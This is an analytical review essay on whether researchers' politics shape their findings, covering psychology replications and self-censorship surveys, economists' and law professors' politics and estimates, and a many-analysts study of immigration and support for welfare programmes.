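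Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, whichever group of raters the team relied on. In the preprint that Singal describes, slant explained less than 2% of the variation in replication success, and the raters' own politics made no difference. Slant was also unrelated to the article's citation count and to the size of the original effect. The statistical strength of the original result consistently predicted whether it would replicate.

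But Reinero and colleagues found modest evidence that strongly slanted research replicated less well, whether the slant was liberal or conservative. In the preprint, the reduction was 34% when the students rated the articles and 6% when the online sample did. Both figures come from the same replications, so the size of the effect depends heavily on who judged the slant, and relying on either figure would be unwise. If the effect is real, reviewers may be too lenient with striking political claims of any kind.

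Honeycutt and Jussim say the study tested a bad hypothesis badly. Their best criticism is that very few of the 194 articles had any political slant. The study reports percentages without counts, from which they infer that the students rated about 20 articles as liberal and 4 as conservative, and the online sample rated about 6 as liberal and 4 as conservative. Four articles are too few to establish a replication rate. If two of them had replicated, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 93%. The raters used a five-point scale, so mildly slanted articles presumably contributed something to the analysis too, but they don't help much if the critics are right that politics matters mainly on heated subjects.

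Few of these subjects were controversial. The first study on the liberal list was about whether reading literary fiction helps people understand other minds, and many on the conservative list were about sex or romance. According to PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*, the researchers warned that articles with available replications don't fully represent the field, and that the labels "liberal" and "conservative" may be too broad.

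Honeycutt and Jussim think the result is probably right anyway. They say so many other things affect which papers get published, including a preference for dramatic findings and famous authors, that politics is unlikely to make a visible difference to replication. They add that scholars who study political bias never predicted such a difference. Their argument concedes more than the point about replication, because the same influences could also hide the advantage they expect left-leaning work to have in getting into prestigious journals.

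They go too far when they suggest that a leading journal's decision to publish the paper despite its flaws is plausible evidence of political bias. If publishing a study that finds no bias counts as evidence of bias, it's hard to see what could count as evidence against bias.

### Errors that a replication repeats

A replication uses the same procedure on new people, so it tests whether the same questions get the same answers, not whether the questions were good. If other researchers gave Altemeyer's questions about compulsory prayer to a new sample, they would probably get his result again, and the study would count as a success. Similarly, people who disagree that a major environmental catastrophe is coming "soon" will keep disagreeing in new studies, even if researchers mislabel this as denial each time.

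Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak found such an error in their own work. Their scale of actively open-minded thinking asked people about their willingness to revise their "beliefs". They meant ordinary beliefs about the world, which evidence can settle, but religious respondents seem to have thought of their faith. This made religious people look much more closed-minded about secular matters than they were, and repeating the study would have reproduced the same correlation. Honeycutt and Jussim report that the error went unnoticed for nearly two decades, until Stanovich and Toplak saw unexpectedly strong correlations with religiosity and rechecked the wording.

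Researchers can also disagree over what a result means even when it replicates. Honeycutt and Jussim point out that one well-known article treats a correlation of about 0.11 between implicit bias and discrimination as important, while another treats an effect of the same size as trivial when it concerns differences between men and women. They consider these readings contradictory and say each suits the left. The contradiction isn't as clear as they claim, because a small bias can add up over thousands of hiring decisions, while a small average difference in a personality trait may have few consequences.

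Some questions never come up. At a 2019 conference session on political bias in ordinary people, one camp argued that liberals and conservatives are equally biased, and the other that conservatives are more biased. Nobody defended the possibility that liberals are more biased. Honeycutt and Jussim consider this a blind spot, and one can notice the omission without believing that liberals are more biased.

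Replication projects also miss studies that nobody published. The political scientist L. J. Zigerell found 17 unpublished experiments on racial bias, with over 13,000 respondents in nationally representative surveys. Together, they detected no bias against black people among white respondents, but some bias in favour of black people among black respondents. Researchers often leave studies unpublished simply because they found no effect, but Honeycutt and Jussim note that the result for black respondents was statistically significant and also went unpublished. That makes political motives more plausible but doesn't establish them. Whatever the motive, readers of the published literature would have overestimated how consistently such experiments find bias against black people.

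The two sides have conflicting evidence on citations. Honeycutt and Jussim compare two articles on gender bias in science hiring. The first, published in 2012, found bias against women in one experiment with 127 participants. The second, published in 2015, found bias in favour of women in five experiments with 873 participants. From 2015 to late 2019, the 2012 article gathered 1,470 citations and the 2015 article 194. Honeycutt and Jussim found a similar imbalance across ten papers on gender bias in peer review. The four that reported bias favouring men had 51.5 citations a year, compared with 9 for the six that did not, although those six had far larger samples.

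Reinero and colleagues, who didn't choose their articles for their politics, found no link between slant and citations, but they had few slanted articles to work with. One of the hand-picked comparisons involves a famous study with little connection to politics, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. After a replication failed, the original was still cited more than four times as often as the replication. Researchers evidently prefer memorable findings to corrections in general, so only part of the gap in the gender literature, if any, is likely to be political.

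### What psychologists keep to themselves

These tests all rely on written work, but *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) studied what professors are reluctant to say. In early 2021 the researchers interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. The most common answers involved genetic or evolutionary explanations for differences between groups, especially where women do worse than men or black people worse than white people. The researchers drew up ten statements from the interviews. Late that year they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 responded.

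Respondents rated each statement from 0 to 100 on how confident they were that it was true or false, how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting, and how strongly they thought scholars should be discouraged from testing it. The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements. For belief, 0 means certain that the statement is false and 100 means certain that it is true.

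| Statement (shortened) | Belief | Reluctance to share | Discourage research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 | 9 |
| Academia discriminates against black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 | 6 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
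| Demographic diversity at work often leads to worse performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

On every statement, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. For nine of the ten, those who thought the statement more likely to be true were more reluctant to say so, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. On the tenth, about discrimination against black people in academia, those who doubted the claim were more reluctant, with a correlation of −0.56. So on all ten subjects, the more reluctant professors were those whose views would offend progressives. More conservative respondents reported more reluctance on every subject, although "more conservative" here mostly means less liberal, since only about 7% placed themselves to the right of the midpoint.

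Silence of this kind can make a field look more united than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts accept some claim and 60 reject it. If half of those who reject it speak up, but only a quarter of those who accept it do, an outsider hears 30 voices against and 10 in favour. Opinion that is really split 60 to 40 then looks like 75 to 25. In general, if a share p of the experts accept the claim and speak up with probability a, while the others do so with probability b, the share of voices in favour is

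pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When a and b are equal, this equals p, so silence doesn't distort the outsider's impression even if most experts say nothing. It misleads only when one side is quieter than the other, which is the pattern Clark and colleagues found. Their data don't show how large the distortion is, because a reluctance score isn't a probability of keeping quiet, and the researchers had no way to check what respondents said at conferences.

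The views that people withhold may be false. Clark and colleagues take no position on whether any of the ten statements is true, and respondents leaned towards rejecting the claim about race, genes and intelligence even in an anonymous survey. But if people never voice a mistaken belief, their colleagues cannot correct it.

Many respondents expected to suffer for speaking openly. On a scale of risk from 0 to 100, the average was 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for being shunned by some peers and 18 for losing their job. Tenured professors were just as reluctant to speak openly as untenured ones, probably because tenure doesn't protect them from being disliked. Clark and colleagues note that only 40% had no fear of being fired, and conclude that most professors hold beliefs they think would put their jobs at greater risk if expressed. That conclusion is too strong, since the other 60% includes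 anyone who moved the slider even slightly above zero.

Their colleagues are more tolerant than these fears suggest. Respondents were asked about a scholar who offered genetic or evolutionary explanations for race or sex differences. Their support averaged 6 out of 100 for firing the scholar, 12 for refusing to publish the work whatever its merits and 15 for shunning the scholar. They also felt contempt for peers who start petitions to retract papers on moral grounds. The authors suggest that a vocal minority may have created a climate that most of the profession dislikes.

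A minority can do a lot of damage when a decision needs several people's approval. If one reviewer in ten would block a paper for its politics, a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers has a 27% chance of getting at least one of them. So professors can be right to worry about their careers even if most of their colleagues would treat them fairly.

Gender also divided respondents, sometimes sharply. Men's average belief that the sexes differ psychologically because of evolution was 75, while women's was 53. Gender still predicted belief on eight of the ten statements after controlling for politics and age, so a department could widen its range of opinion on these subjects without recruiting any conservatives.

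The survey's main weakness is its response rate of about 10%. The respondents closely resembled the wider group in age, gender, rank and politics, but they may have differed in how they felt about taboos. Clark and colleagues think the most cautious professors may have stayed away, which would mean the survey understates belief in the taboo claims. It could also overstate belief, because people who resent the taboos had a good reason to take part. The researchers chose the ten statements for being controversial, so the results are weak evidence about psychologists' reluctance to discuss uncontroversial subjects.

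### Whether peer review is enough

Diego Reinero and Jay Van Bavel, two of the psychologists who ran the replication study, explain in Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* why a liberal field might still produce sound work. They argue that groupthink arises when people sit in a room under pressure to agree with a powerful leader, whereas journals send a paper to several experts who judge it separately and anonymously. They call this process "almost perfectly engineered to root out groupthink" and take reviewers' frequent disagreement as a sign that it works.

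Having reviewers work separately removes the pressure to conform, but it doesn't give them different assumptions. If three reviewers all take for granted that a question about environmental catastrophe measures denial, each will miss the problem, even if they disagree about everything else in the paper. Peer review therefore protects better against a dominant colleague than against a belief that nearly everyone in the field shares.

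Honeycutt and Jussim reply by listing failures of peer review. In one experiment, papers by researchers at prestigious universities were resubmitted under the names of obscure institutions, and journals rejected almost all of them. Over 90% of the literature on antidepressants presented them as effective, although half of the underlying studies had not found this. Neither case involves party politics. A hoax they also mention comes closer, because journals welcomed absurd papers that claimed to advance social justice. But the hoaxers did not test equally absurd papers with a conservative message, so they could not show that the politics made the difference. That would have required a comparison like the one in Abramowitz and colleagues' experiment.

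The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from academic ambition. Reinero and Van Bavel think scientists care more about publications and tenure than about partisan causes, which helps keep politics out of their work. Honeycutt and Jussim think ambition lets politics influence research, because careers depend on the good opinion of colleagues and a sensible researcher will avoid subjects that annoy them. The fears that Clark and colleagues recorded fit Honeycutt and Jussim's account better. But Reinero and Van Bavel were mainly concerned with whether published findings hold up, and researchers can report their results honestly while avoiding whole topics.

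Clark and colleagues recommend more adversarial collaborations to settle such disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) describes the promise of these projects as still "almost entirely theoretical". The replication study illustrates one difficulty. Crawford invited Jussim to join an early version, but Jussim declined because he thought the test was too weak to show anything, so he remained free to reject the result.

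## Economics and law: whether scholars' politics predict their conclusions

Reinero and colleagues found few clearly slanted psychology articles to test. Economics is easier to study because, although it leans left (4.5 Democrats per Republican in the 2016 count), it has enough economists on the right to compare the two sides' results. The most thorough comparison is *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024).

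Many economists regard their subject as non-partisan, partly because a purely political assumption is hard to hide in a mathematical model, where assumptions are explicit (Sablik 2014, *Economics and Ideology*). The economist George Stigler thought the profession's norms kept politics out, but he also wrote in 1959 that competent use of respectable theory could support any position. He thought economists agree as much as they do because they agree about which effects are large and which are small. If he was right, politics could do the most damage by influencing the estimates of those effects.

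### Predicting politics from prose

Jelveh and colleagues matched more than 53,000 names from the membership lists of the American Economic Association to federal records of campaign donations and to 35 petitions, such as those for and against the government's stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis. They classed economists as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1) if both sources pointed the same way, or if the only available source pointed clearly one way. Of the 238 economists who appeared in both sources, 164 leaned left in both and 73 leaned right in both. None donated to one side and signed petitions for the other.

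The team then collected 62,888 journal articles from 1991 to 2008 and 17,503 working papers from 1973 to 2011. These included work by 2,471 of the economists whose politics they knew. They used a computer program to count the phrases in those economists' papers and identify which ones left-leaning or right-leaning authors used more.

Left-leaning authors write more about "child care", "health insurance" and the "minimum wage", and right-leaning authors about "stock returns", "rent seeking" and the "median voter". Most of this difference in vocabulary reflects what people study, so the team sorted the papers by topic and allowed the same phrase to have a different political leaning in each. "Transaction cost" is the most right-leaning two-word phrase in research on labour discrimination but the most left-leaning one in research on macroeconomic policy. In papers on education, left-leaning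 authors mention affirmative action and the preschool programme Head Start, while right-leaning authors mention human capital and cognitive skill.

The team trained the program on four-fifths of the economists and tested it on the rest. Given a random pair of one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist, the best version placed the right-leaning one further right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the adjustment for topic, the figure was 69%. The correlation between predicted and actual politics was at most 0.37, so the predictions account for at most about 14% of the variation. An article from Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, overstates these results when it claims that the researchers could "accurately determine" an economist's politics from academic writing alone, since even the best version put more than one pair in four in the wrong order.

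The scores are more convincing when averaged over many papers. The team's ranking of journals closely matches an earlier one based on how strongly each journal's admirers favour free markets (a rank correlation of 0.87). Among the journals in both rankings, the Journal of Post Keynesian Economics is furthest left and Public Choice furthest right.

### Politics and published estimates

With a score for every economist who had written enough, Jelveh and colleagues could compare authors' politics with their results. They used meta-analyses, which gather many studies' estimates of the same quantity, on subjects including the minimum wage, job training, labour supply, the effect of unions on productivity, and the gender pay gap. An earlier survey of economists had established which policies a high or low value would support. For example, a large loss of jobs from the minimum wage supports conservative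 policy, and a large benefit from job training supports liberal policy. The team reversed the signs where necessary, so that a higher number always meant a more conservative result, and fitted the equation

estimate = γ × (authors' average score) + (a constant for each meta-analysis) + error

Because of the constant, the equation compares minimum-wage studies only with other minimum-wage studies. If authors' politics were unrelated to their results, γ would be about zero.

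In the main version, with 237 estimates, γ was 0.279 with a standard error of 0.102, so economists further to the right reported more conservative results. The team also ran 324 versions of the analysis with different measures and controls. The link was positive in 93% of them, but positive and statistically significant in only 29%. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the papers, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred produced such a consistent pattern. The link is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though the result of any single version is fragile.

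The best evidence that politics plays a part comes from a comparison with less political subjects, such as the value of a recreational area or how quickly poor countries catch up with rich ones. On those subjects, the authors' scores had no detectable connection with their estimates.

The case is weakest for economists whose politics Jelveh and colleagues observed directly, through donations and petitions. When they use only these data, γ is 0.101 with a standard error of 0.099, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although they write that the link remains significant. This version has only 46 estimates, so it doesn't contradict the main finding, but that finding depends on scores inferred from text.

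### What the link would do to a tax rate

The researchers illustrate the size of the effect with the top rate of income tax. The relevant quantity is the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly people's reported income responds to tax. If it is 0.3, then letting top earners keep 1% more of each extra dollar raises their reported income by 0.3%. The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez proposed a formula for the best top rate:

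top rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × elasticity)

The stronger the response, the lower the rate should be. The average elasticity in the meta-analysis the team used is 0.31, which gives a rate of 68%.

Economists who estimate this elasticity have scores from −0.55 to 0.09, with an average of −0.26. In the team's example, moving one point to the right raises the estimate by 0.367. The economist furthest to the left is 0.29 points from the average, so the expected elasticity is 0.31 − (0.367 × 0.29), or about 0.20, and the formula gives a rate of 77%. For the economist furthest to the right, the elasticity is about 0.44 and the rate is 60%.

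That 17-point gap is the study's best-known result, but it is based on a larger link than the main estimate of 0.279. The table repeats the calculation with the main estimate and with both ends of its 95% confidence interval.

| Change in elasticity per point on the political scale | Rate implied by the author furthest left | Rate implied by the author furthest right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.367 (the published example) | 77% | 60% |
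| 0.279 (the main estimate) | 74% | 62% |
| 0.079 (low end of the interval) | 70% | 66% |
| 0.479 (high end of the interval) | 80% | 58% |

The main estimate of the gap is about 12 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 21. In a draft, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) adjusted for topic differently and got a range from 84% to 58%. All these figures also depend on the assumption that a link averaged over several subjects, most of them unrelated to tax, applies to this one.

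A 12-point gap would still matter to a finance ministry. But even the lowest rate in the table is well above the current top federal income tax rate of 37%, so these economists disagree much less than the parties do. Kogut told Columbia Business School that the 17-point difference was big, but smaller than he thinks many people would have predicted.

### Which way the influence runs

A correlation between economists' politics and their findings could arise in three ways. Economists' politics may influence their findings, perhaps without their noticing, when they decide which data to drop or which control to add. The findings may instead influence the politics, since someone who keeps finding that taxes discourage work has a reason to vote for lower taxes. Or something else may shape both, such as a graduate school that teaches a particular method along with a particular political outlook.

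Researchers' choice of method could also produce the link without any dishonesty. Journals prefer statistically significant results, so researchers have an incentive to pick the method most likely to detect the effect they expect. If their expectations follow their politics, their estimates will too. The team couldn't rule this out because labour supply, the only subject in their sample with a good variety of methods, had too few studies.

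Jelveh and colleagues tentatively favour the view that politics influences findings. To test whether findings instead influence politics, they predicted each economist's politics from the first half of their papers, and the predictions were still linked to the estimates. Political scores from the first and second halves of a career were also very similar, which suggests that few economists change their politics in response to surprising results.

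This makes late conversions an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out early ones, because economists read a great deal of evidence before they publish anything, and some may have formed their politics from it. The comparison with less political subjects doesn't settle the matter either, because findings on a subject like the value of a recreational area wouldn't change anyone's party. Better evidence would require giving economists of different politics the same question and data.

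The publishing process seems a less likely cause. Sablik, describing an early version of the study, reported no correlation between editors' politics and those of the articles they published, and found this reassuring. The published paper is less reassuring, because journals and their editors do tend to lean the same way, but the correlation nearly vanishes once the analysis accounts for each journal's usual slant. An editor's politics therefore don't seem to change a journal's slant much, though authors may still choose a journal, or adapt their language to it, because of its reputation.

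### A panel that mostly agreed

If politics strongly influenced economists' conclusions, leading economists should divide into liberal and conservative camps on policy. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, looked for such camps in a panel run by the University of Chicago's business school. About 40 economists, drawn equally from the top seven departments and chosen to include different political persuasions, had said whether they agreed with, disagreed with or were uncertain about 80 statements on policy.

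Only 6% of responses contradicted the majority view, either by disagreeing when most of the panel agreed or by agreeing when most disagreed. On 32 of the 80 statements, nobody contradicted the majority. If "uncertain" also counts as a departure when most of the panel took a side, 30% of responses differed from the most common one.

The panel disagreed mainly on subjects with little research. The share of "uncertain" responses was 25 percentage points lower for statements with a large academic literature than for statements with none, and the share contradicting the majority was 8 points lower. The panel was most divided over whether fracking would significantly boost American exports, which was a new question in 2012 and not an obviously partisan one.

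Gordon and Dahl then picked out statements on which belief in efficient markets would lead to one answer and concern about inequality or market failure to the other. If the panel were split into two camps, some panellists would consistently give the first answer and others the second. The differences between panellists were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.70). Economists from the same department or graduate school were no more likely to agree with each other, and two people who had worked in Washington for opposite parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair.

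Jelveh and colleagues reanalysed the same panel's responses and reached a different conclusion. Panellists with more conservative scores chose the conservative answer significantly more often, and so did those with a record of conservative donations or petitions. The two results are compatible because Gordon and Dahl looked for differences of any kind among the panellists, without information about who was liberal or conservative. A test for one particular pattern can detect it even when it is much weaker. Politics probably influences this panel's answers, but too little to split it into camps.

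The form of the questions also hides some disagreement. An economist who thinks the best top tax rate is 77% and another who thinks it is 60% would both agree that 50% is too low. The political link appears in a sample made up largely of research on subjects like the minimum wage and labour supply, which are among the most heavily studied in economics. This counts against Gordon and Dahl's suggestion that prior beliefs matter mainly when evidence is scarce. Even a large literature may settle the direction of an effect while leaving its size in dispute.

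A panel from seven elite departments may also be unusually united. The Bet On It blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* challenges Gordon and Dahl with a survey that asked economics professors 17 questions about expanding government intervention. Democratic and Republican voters gave similar answers on average to some questions but were far apart on many. Only 49.3% of the professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Some of the difference between the two surveys comes from the questions, because asking whether government should do more invites people to express their values, whereas many of the panel's statements are predictions.

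### When the name on a statement changes

Economists may also judge an argument by who makes it. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) ran an online experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Participants read statements by prominent economists and reported how much they agreed. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a non-mainstream economist with a different ideology, or no one.

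Participants agreed significantly less with a statement when a less mainstream name replaced the mainstream one. Yet 82% of them had said that people should judge a statement only by its content, according to *The economic mainstream is biased. Who'd have thought it?* (2019), a summary on the British blog Tax Research UK.

That headline leaves out half of the finding, because agreement also fell when the statement had no name attached. Respect for famous economists can explain that drop, but prejudice against outsiders can't. Another blog's title for its post on the study, *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (Marginal Revolution, 2019), is fairer.

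Javdani and Chang argue that participants weren't relying on the name for the sensible reason that a statement from someone with a good record is more likely to be right. Specialists in the subject, who should need the name least, responded to it about as much as everyone else. Changing or removing the name also made no difference to how confident participants were in their judgments. The finding about specialists is the stronger evidence, because people can lose a useful clue without feeling less confident.

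The size of the effect differed substantially between economists of different political orientations, which suggests that ideology had some influence. But the experiment compared mainstream economists with outsiders rather than left with right. A profession with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still dismiss ideas from outside its dominant school, and counting party registrations wouldn't reveal that bias.

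### Law professors

Law professors have a more lopsided political ratio than economists. In *An Empirical Study of Political Bias in Legal Scholarship* (2015), Adam Chilton and Eric Posner compared the political donations of professors at elite American law schools with the slant of their articles. Researchers had long studied whether judges' politics influence their rulings, and Chilton and Posner asked the same question about scholars. Professors who gave to Democrats tended to write liberal scholarship and those who gave to Republicans tended to write conservative scholarship, a statistically significant relationship.

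The correlation in law is less surprising than the one in economics, because many legal articles argue openly for how a court should read a statute or the constitution, and such arguments often depend on values. A liberal professor who defends a liberal reading hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But an estimate of how many jobs a minimum wage destroys shouldn't depend on who calculates it, so a correlation with politics is more worrying in economics.

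Students edit most American law reviews, while other economists review articles for economics journals. Scholars' politics are linked to their conclusions in both fields, so expert review evidently doesn't always remove the link. It may well weaken it, but the studies can't show by how much, because one measures the slant of arguments and the other measures the size of numerical estimates. Both studies also rely on scholars who donate or sign petitions, who are probably more political than their colleagues.

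### What a minority does and doesn't secure

Political slant is easier to detect in a field with a sizeable political minority, because researchers can compare the two sides' conclusions. Jelveh and colleagues chose economics partly because other social sciences have too few Republicans for this comparison. A 2005 study of California universities found 2.8 Democrats per Republican in economics and 44 per Republican in sociology. If everyone in a field leaned the same way, their politics could push every estimate in the same direction without producing a correlation. The correlation in economics therefore does not show that economics is more slanted than sociology, where a similar analysis might find nothing even if the slant were worse.

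Researchers who can measure the link can try to correct for it. The economists who study taxable income average −0.26 on the political scale. If the main estimate of the link were causal, a group averaging zero would report an elasticity of about 0.38 instead of 0.31, and the formula would give a recommended top rate of 64% instead of 68%. But zero is only the middle of the scale, and the true elasticity could be higher or lower than 0.38. The correction is useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on who did the research, which in this case is not very much.

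A political minority in a profession may not provide disagreement on every subject, because people choose what to study. Jelveh and colleagues checked the CVs of economists at 25 top departments and ten business schools. Specialists in finance, macroeconomics and industrial organisation (the study of how firms compete) had more conservative scores, as did business school professors, while labour economists were considerably more liberal. Among those who study taxable income, the most conservative author scored only 0.09, although predicted scores tend to understate how far people are from the centre.

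An appendix to the 2022 draft by Jelveh and colleagues explains how peer review could encourage this sorting. In their model, economists care about expressing their own politics, about being neutral and about their careers. Reviewers prefer papers close to the average politics of their field. The slant an economist chooses for a paper is then

slant = λΦ × (own politics) + (1 − λ) × (field's average politics)

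Here λ is the weight the economist gives to personal aims rather than career, and Φ is the share of that weight that goes to politics rather than neutrality. If both are one half, an economist slightly right of centre, at 0.1, would write papers with a slant of 0.025 in a balanced field. In a field that averages 0.5, the slant would be 0.275, well to the right of the economist's own views.

Economists in the model do best in the field closest to their own politics. With two fields, everyone left of the median could therefore end up in one and everyone right of it in the other, while the profession as a whole still looked balanced. Real fields are far more mixed, but partial sorting is enough to weaken the checks that a minority provides.

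For example, if Republicans are 18% of a profession and spread evenly, a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers has a 45% chance of getting at least one Republican. If they are 30% of one half of the profession and 6% of the other, and each half reviews its own papers, the chance is 66% in the first half and 17% in the second. Authors in the second half would be only slightly more likely to get a Republican reviewer than social psychologists are to get a conservative one.

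Jelveh and colleagues expect that stricter research designs and analysis plans written in advance would reduce the influence of politics on particular estimates. But they warn that scholars who can no longer adjust their results might look harder for fields where colleagues share their outlook. This is speculation, and their data are too old to test it.

Outside pressure can also narrow the choice of topics. In early 2025, the press published a list of words, including "diversity" and "climate crisis", that American government agencies were using to screen research grants. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, found that the share of economists' papers using the listed words to discuss gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at universities that depend more on federal money, relative to those that depend less. About half of the decline came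 from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, so economists weren't only rewording their abstracts.

The decline also extended to papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which points to self-censorship more than to cancelled grants. The estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers classified authors by each author's own university. If the estimate holds up, a government can change what economists study within about a year without changing who the economists are or how they vote.

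## Immigration research: 71 teams, one dataset and a disputed result

The economists in Jelveh and colleagues' study chose their own topics and data, which made it hard to tell whether their politics changed their estimates. A many-analysts study avoids part of this problem, because independent teams answer the same question with the same data. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They also asked participants for their views on immigration before showing them any data, so other researchers could later check whether those views predicted the results.

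### One question and 1,253 answers

The organisers recruited researchers through academic networks and social media, and promised co-authorship to everyone who completed the work, regardless of their results. Seventy-three teams of one to three people finished. The later dispute concerns 71 of these teams, made up of 158 researchers, mostly sociologists or political scientists.

Each team first reproduced a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no effect of immigration on support for social programmes in 17 European countries. The teams then extended the analysis however they thought best. They had five rounds of an international survey on whether the government should be responsible for things like health care, housing and jobs, along with immigration figures for each country.

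The organisers converted every result to a common scale. An estimate of 0.05 means that when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, say from 10% to 11%, the share of people who support social programmes rises by five points. Most of the 1,253 estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were below −0.071 and a tenth were above 0.052. Breznau and Borjas report in *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem* that more than half of the models found no clear effect, a quarter found that immigration reduces support and 17% found that it increases support.

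The spread might have two main explanations: less skilled researchers choose worse methods, or researchers favour methods that confirm their existing beliefs. Breznau and colleagues found little support for either and concluded that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance". They found that even the teams' recorded design choices explained very little, and attributed the rest to the many small decisions that go into any analysis.

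Some of the spread in results may reflect different hypotheses rather than disagreement. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could choose among two main measures of immigration and six kinds of social programme. For example, immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits but leave support for pensions unchanged. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce the usual situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence, but the freedom to choose also means that a team's politics could affect which version of the question it answered.

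### Why a second analysis reached the opposite conclusion

The first analysis compared teams with different views on immigration while holding their methods constant. George Borjas of Harvard suspected that this had hidden the effect of politics. If researchers' views influence their results by influencing their methods, holding methods constant removes that effect from the comparison.

Borjas therefore reanalysed the data with Breznau, who had led the original project. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), they classified teams by their members' answers to a question about whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher (0) or more relaxed (6). Nearly half of the researchers chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6. Because so few researchers chose 1 or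 2, one such member was usually enough for a team to count as anti-immigration.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages are in the order one would expect if researchers found what suited their politics, but they are close together. The difference is clearer among the "large" estimates, meaning those in the lowest or highest tenth of all estimates. The numbers are still small, since 11.9% of 134 models is only 16.

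The main analysis fitted the equation

estimate = α × (team's views on immigration) + controls + error

The equation controlled for each team's size, statistical skill, experience of the topic and mix of academic disciplines. It left out the team's methods, for the reason Borjas had given. With these controls, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than those of anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 0.031 (p = 0.008). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the gap could be modest or very large. A gap of 0.085 means that, if the immigrant share rose by one percentage point, the two kinds of team would differ by 8.5 percentage points in their estimates of the change in public support.

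Only nine teams were anti-immigration, a weakness Borjas and Breznau acknowledge. They also compared the 31 pro-immigration teams with all the others and found a gap of 0.040, with a standard error of 0.016. That comparison is safer because it doesn't depend on those nine teams alone. Some restrictionists may also have posed as moderates because the organisers could see their answers, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

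Views on immigration still explain little of the spread, since the whole equation, including the controls, accounts for about 7% of the variation in estimates. Teams with greater statistical skill reported higher estimates, and teams with more experience of the topic reported lower ones. Each of these links was about as large as the difference between pro-immigration and moderate teams. Neither has an obvious political explanation, so a link of this size isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

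It is also unclear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. Borjas and Breznau treat public support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so they count a positive estimate as good news about immigration. A reader commenting on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) objects that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for the welfare state. Most participants in this study were sociologists and political scientists, so such libertarians were probably rare. Researchers' views on immigration were almost unrelated to what they expected to find (a correlation of −0.08), and their expectations didn't predict their estimates, so any bias came from what they wanted to be true rather than what they expected.

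### How the teams' methods differed

Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five design choices, out of 103 decisions that the original project had recorded:

- whether to combine answers about different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving each year, net of departures
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have circumstances in common
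- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by at most 13 percentage points in how often they made any single analytical choice. The two sides differed in how they combined these choices. The teams used 58 combinations. Only anti-immigration teams used the ones with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used the ones with the highest.

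To measure how much this mattered, Borjas and Breznau replaced each estimate with the average for its combination of the five choices. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was then 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. With a different measure of the teams' views, the choices accounted for 54% of the gap.

These percentages probably overstate the role of the five choices. If only anti-immigration teams used a certain combination, its average is the average of what those teams found. Any other difference in their results, including one due to chance, then counts as an effect of their design. Picking five decisions out of 103 also makes it easier to find a pattern that fits these particular teams.

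The project's peer reviews give some independent evidence on the quality of the research designs. Four or five other participants scored each design without knowing whose it was or what it had found. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above the average, followed by anti-immigration teams at 0.03 and pro-immigration teams at −0.33. Since most participants leaned pro-immigration, the reviewers evidently weren't favouring their own side. Hiding the results probably helped. In a Norwegian experiment that Borjas and Breznau cite, researchers rated the same study design more highly when its conclusion was left-liberal.

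But a low score doesn't prove a design was wrong. All the participants had just reproduced a study that found no effect, and reviewers may have preferred designs that resembled it. Borjas and Breznau accept that an unusual design might come closer to the truth.

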